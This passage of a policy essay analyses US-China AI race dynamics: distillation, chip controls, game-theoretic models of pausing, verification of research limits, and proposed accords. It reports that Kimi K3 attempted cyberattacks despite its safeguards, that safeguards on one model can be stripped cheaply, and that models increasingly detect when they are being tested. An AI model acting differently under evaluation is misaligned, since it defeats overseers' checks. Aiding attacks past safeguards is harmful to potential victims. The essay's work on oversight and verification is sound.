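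The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is better at ordinary coding than at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so their answers would contain few working attacks for Kimi K3 to learn from. If so, a country that deploys AI publicly lets its rival copy some of the system's abilities, while a country that uses the system only internally gives away less. Easy copying then reduces the reward for public deployment more than the reward for using AI secretly to speed up research.

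American export controls on AI chips mainly slow a follower's own research, while better security slows diffusion. Gan compares the two:

| Change | Catch-up time | Global risk if the leader pauses as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
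| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

The calculations leave out the cost and difficulty of each measure. They also assume that the leader spends the extra time on safety research and that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. A government could instead decide that a longer lead makes winning more valuable. Under the earlier formula, lengthening the lag from seven to nine months raises the accepted risk from 25 to 31 percent, so controls meant to give the leader time to be careful could lead it to rush.

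The evidence on how well chip controls work is mixed. By Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, the gap narrowed while the controls were in force, and ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese developers have responded by using computing power more efficiently. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so this doesn't show that they failed. Ahmed says export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap again.

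### How easy catch-up can help or harm

Easy catch-up lowers the reward for taking risks. In Katz and Shapiro's model of imitation, finishing second can even be better than finishing first when copying is very cheap. Commercial rewards may also shrink. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

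But spillovers can also lead a lagging state to accept more risk by improving its chance of winning. Under the rule for followers derived from Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that expects to stay two years behind and has a 5 percent chance of winning by deploying now accepts a 9 percent risk of disaster. If spillovers cut the lag to one year and raise its chance of winning to 30 percent, it accepts a 19 percent risk. The better chance raises the accepted risk by more than the smaller loss from coming second lowers it. If the lag falls to three months and the chance rises to 45 percent, the accepted risk drops to 6 percent. A partial spillover can therefore be more dangerous than either none or a nearly complete one.

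Spillovers also give dangerous abilities to people outside both governments. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. A leader that withholds a dangerous model may gain only a few months before others release something similar. That delay helps if companies use it to repair their software, but withholding the model can't prevent the harm by itself.

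Fear of copying can lead to secrecy. The House committee reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, after years of Chinese companies giving many of theirs away. Secrecy may preserve a lead, but it also hides how close the two sides are and whether either has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, not knowing this can keep both sides racing. As computing power grows, a state has less time to respond to a rival's secret advance, which makes agreements harder to sustain.

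Secrecy can also keep safety research from spreading. Gan calculates that if the follower continues through the dangerous period after the leader has finished, the global risk is 94 percent even when the leader pauses for a year to work on safety. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. A government could try to share safety findings while protecting the methods that make AI more capable, but some research contributes to both safety and capability. Better testing, for example, can reveal a system's dangers and show its developer how to improve it.

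## Verification and agreements to slow down

Two governments that both wanted to slow down AI would each need to know whether the other had done so, and each has reasons to keep its work secret. Arms control has faced the same difficulty since the Cold War. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as cooperation between potential enemies, so the two sides don't have to trust each other, but they do need verification, meaning ways to check that the other side keeps a limit.

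Gan points out that rivals have reached such agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Cooperation is easier when few parties share a large stake, and a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. A 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a breach matters, and having time to respond. If a government discovers a rival's secret AI programme only after the rival has overtaken it, it may have no useful response left.

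Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also leave a state vulnerable. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre is idle might also learn how to attack it or copy its software. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to comply with the agreement.

### When a rival sees a stop late

In *Racing to Ruin*, each side stops developing AI for good once the danger outgrows its gains, if its rival sees the stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if the rival learns of the stop late. In one of their examples, if the unit of time is a year, development raises a side's own income at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent. The hazard rate is 1 per year while either side is developing, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

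If both sides race until disaster strikes, each expects the equivalent of 1.2 years of its present income. If both stop now, each gets 10 years' worth. A side that stops alone loses ground and stays in danger until its rival learns of the stop and follows. With an average detection lag of one year, stopping alone is still worth 4.7 years of income, so the two sides won't race forever. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if the average lag is at least

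$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha},$$

where $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, $\alpha$ is the growth a side gets from its own progress, $\beta$ is the harm from its rival's progress and $r$ is the discount rate. This is 15 years in the example. The limit is so generous because the danger is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of development. Larger gains from development make it stricter. If a side's own income grew at 90 percent instead of 50, the limit would be about four years.

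Even with a shorter lag, each side would rather stop second, so it may continue past the point where both would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. But a side gains little by continuing when the lag is short, so the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### Why faster detection can backfire

A government may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a type of rival that races forever, whatever the danger. A government convinced that a lead in AI will become permanent might behave this way.

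Suppose both sides are willing to stop, but each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing. For the same example, the next table gives the value of each option in years of present income. The first two options assume that a willing rival stops today, and the other two assume that it races until it learns of a stop.

| Average detection lag | Stop today | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
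|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.48 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

With a four-year lag, waiting for confirmation is so dangerous that each side prefers to stop today if it expects a willing rival to stop too. Two willing sides can therefore stop together, but they can also end up racing.

With a one-year lag, confirmation comes sooner, so each side prefers to race until it has proof that the other has stopped. But if both wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, because the rival probably won't follow, and even a willing rival would take a year to notice. So both sides race to disaster in every equilibrium. With a three-month lag, stopping first is better than racing forever, so one side can stop and a willing rival will follow.

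Faster detection therefore makes stopping harder until the lag is short enough for one side to stop first. In this example, stopping is impossible at lags between about six months and two and a half years. The problem arises only if each side puts the chance that the other is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 percent. Governments could also avoid it by putting inspectors in place before an agreed stopping date, which would cut the lag from years to weeks in a single step.

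### Hidden capabilities

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two sides can advance at the pace of safety instead of stopping. Each side keeps to that pace as long as it sees the other doing so, and races forever once it sees a breach. A company's best internal model can be well ahead of the one it sells, and the paper adds a fixed period during which a new model stays hidden. A side could then race in secret for that long before its rival noticed.

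Their formula gives the longest hidden period for which this arrangement holds. The table uses the first case discussed earlier for this model (own growth of 2, harm from the rival of 1 and safety at half of full speed), with a constant hazard above the safe level. Time is again measured in years.

| Hazard rate above the safe level | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | pacing never holds |
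| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | any length |

When the hazard is very high, secrecy doesn't matter, because racing is a bad choice even if nobody responds. In the middle of the hazard range, a belief in compounding makes secrecy more damaging. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, raising a side's own growth from 2 to 2.2 cuts the longest hidden period from seven months to four.

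These months are not estimates of real limits, because the model assumes that a hidden system brings no gains and poses no danger until its release. Companies already use their most capable systems internally to speed up research, so both the gains and the danger can begin before a rival sees anything.

### How much monitoring two countries would pay for

In Gan's two-country game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the country that waits gets 0.6. With monitoring, a country that discovers its rival's secret advance early enough can restart its own programme, so the cheat gets only the racing payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

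If the chance of timely discovery is $q$, cheating is worth $3.2-2.2q$. This is no better than complying once $q$ reaches 32 percent. Gan assumes that if one country cheats, monitoring exposes it at a constant rate of $m$ findings a month. The chance of a finding within a response window of $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$, so deterrence requires

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0}=\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

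With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 findings a month, which means that discovering a cheat would take 31 months on average.

Monitoring that produces $m$ findings a month costs each country $27m$, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will therefore pay for more than $1.5/27$, or about 0.056, findings a month. The response window must then be at least 6.9 months, because a shorter one would require more monitoring.

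The longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret programme would need to catch up, even if both countries have complied until then. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The country that is behind would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years later.

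| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race. The visible gap between them is the same as on the first day, so a government watching only that gap would miss the change. A rule giving inspectors a fixed ten months to find a breach would be adequate at the start but too slow a year later.

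The 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but one that cheats anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Verification with even a 50 percent chance of discovering cheating within 12 months would cost slightly more than either country is willing to pay. A government that believes a rival's breakthrough would end its independence will probably find such odds unacceptable.

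### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The two rows on the value of control apply Gan's formulas to other values, and the remaining rows are Gan's own results.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
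| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Strategic control is worth 3 instead of 4 | about 30 |
| Strategic control is worth 5 instead of 4 | about 14 |
| Leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never holds |

When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds for the first 31.8 months of the 36-month pause. After that, cheating could no longer succeed, because a secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

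Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without speeding up a secret advance. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. The gain remains as long as checking the safety work raises monitoring costs by less than 27 percent.

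Beliefs about compounding affect the value a government places on strategic control. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance gains more by cheating successfully. Raising the value of strategic control from 3 to 5 halves the life of the agreement, even with the same technology and inspectors.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower copies more slowly as it nears a paused leader, but its own research doesn't slow down. A follower that is six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at the original price, but an agreement could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

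If the two sides are also equal in capability, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if winning takes a 12-month lead, but it never holds if a six-month lead is enough. An agreement between the United States and China will therefore need better monitoring as China's own research improves.

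A large advantage going into the talks doesn't necessarily help the leader. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. A government that tightens chip controls before negotiating could make the follower take longer to catch up but still get a shorter agreement, because the follower has less to lose by breaking it.

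Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart. In the main example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But if a race carries the 80 percent risk in Gan's full scenario, the leader would rather let its rival win than join a race that would probably kill everyone. In that case, monitoring cannot deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable. The agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

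Gan presents the dates as illustrations, because the payoffs are assumptions. The game also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the underlying simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, so a patient government might tolerate a breach that counts as a disaster in the game. The result that growing computing power shortens the response time is much more robust than any of the dates, because it holds in every variant that starts with time to respond.

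### What inspectors can and cannot check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance with limits on AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a draft treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence.

Chips and large data centres are the easiest to verify. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and data centres leave a physical trace that AI research otherwise lacks. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory and inspect the places where they end up. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. No member has used that right, which suggests governments may hesitate to enforce even a strong rule.

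In 2026 a government can confirm that a large data centre exists more easily than it can confirm what happens inside, because many of the tools for proving how chips are being used still need substantial development. Inspectors could review the code and data for each training run in a declared data centre to look for new methods. An automated reviewer could do this and report only breaches, without revealing trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to know that the owner submitted the right code every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

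Research ideas are even harder to control. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 AI chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

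Human researchers can also expose a secret project. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to pay or protect whistleblowers. Governments would lose this source of evidence if AI took over the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. Automating research would therefore make cheating harder to detect while also doing the most to strengthen the case for compounding returns, which is a reason to agree on limits before it happens.

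Caps on capability are the weakest basis for an agreement. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks one, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Low scores therefore would not establish that a country had complied, though an unexpected jump in scores could justify an inspection.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and sceptics can fairly conclude that verification will never be complete. Two replies partly answer them. Deterrence doesn't need certainty, as Gan's 32 percent shows, and inspectors can stop a secret project from using its new methods to train a large model in declared data centres. Neither reply helps if a small, hidden cluster is enough to build something dangerous.

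Coe and Vaynman's objection about exposure applies even to inspections that work perfectly. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Suppose openness also makes each country less secure, a loss of 0.2 on the scale where cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing. The agreement would then hold until about month 14.5 instead of 18.9. Automated reviews that reveal only breaches would reduce this loss, but each government would have to trust that the other could not have tampered with the software.

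Governments could misuse the same powers at home. Scher warns that monitoring could become a tool for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research. Protecting whistleblowers carries little of this risk, but monitoring researchers' computers carries much more. An authoritarian government would probably accept such monitoring more readily than a democracy would.

### The pacing call and the White House accord

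In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing requires.

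The call is explicitly about speed, but it is not binding. Amodei had described the obstacle in January, saying it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which rivals slow down together. The scientists' letter addresses a more immediate need for better monitoring tools, which governments could develop before they agreed on any limit. These tools would lower the cost of monitoring, and in Gan's game a lower cost can add a year to an agreement.

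Critics object that government intervention might mainly protect established AI companies from competition. That could happen even if slowing down is right, so the objection applies mainly to how a government intervenes. A rule requiring companies to promptly disclose their internal capabilities would be less vulnerable to this objection than a licence that only a few large companies could obtain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, prompt disclosure can let two profit-seeking companies pace themselves without further intervention. But disclosure has no effect if the companies consider the danger too low to justify slowing down, and a domestic rule would not apply to a foreign rival.

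The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between the administration and the industry, so any limit on speed would last only as long as companies chose to respect it. The accord also doesn't bind China. Voluntary promises can still be useful if they produce information that outsiders can check. Without that information, a company that kept its promise could not tell whether its competitors had kept theirs, and racing is hardest to stop when companies are unsure of this.

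### Plan A, the Manchester Compact and talks with China

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is much more demanding. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power and train AI only in audited clusters, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. Research would also become transparent.

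Plan A limits speed, binds the two leading rivals and relies mostly on things that inspectors can check. Its weak point is its length, because cooperation in Gan's game holds only to month 27.8, even with a takeoff period twice as long, a six-year pause and matched safety research. A five-year pause would also need cheaper monitoring or a slower build-up of chips. The six years between the agreement and the pause would give both governments time to develop the tools, but also give a determined cheat time to hide chips.

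Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is broader and less specific. The prime minister's office said in November 2026 that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which limits speed. Britain plans to pursue the compact through its 2027 presidency of the G20, so it could in principle include the most important rivals, the United States and China, which are both members. Whether it would bind them depends on terms that have not yet been written.

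The compact's disclosure and independent checks could still make a later limit easier to agree on. They would shorten the time a country could advance unseen if they covered internal models as well as products on sale. Otherwise, a government could comply fully while its most capable systems stayed hidden. The promise that humans will keep control is the hardest part to verify, because inspectors would have to establish how a system might behave in situations that haven't arisen yet.

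For talks between the United States and China, limits on the growth of computing power may be a better starting point than limits on capability, partly because chips are easier to track than ideas. In Gan's model, a paused country's response time shrinks because its rival's computing power keeps growing, so stopping that growth would keep the response time from shrinking further. The drawbacks would be large, since hospitals and businesses run AI on the same chips as researchers, and a country with fewer chips would be agreeing to stay behind. China might accept such a limit only in return for access to computing power or a share of the benefits, and the United States would then be giving up part of the lead it has tried to protect since 2022.
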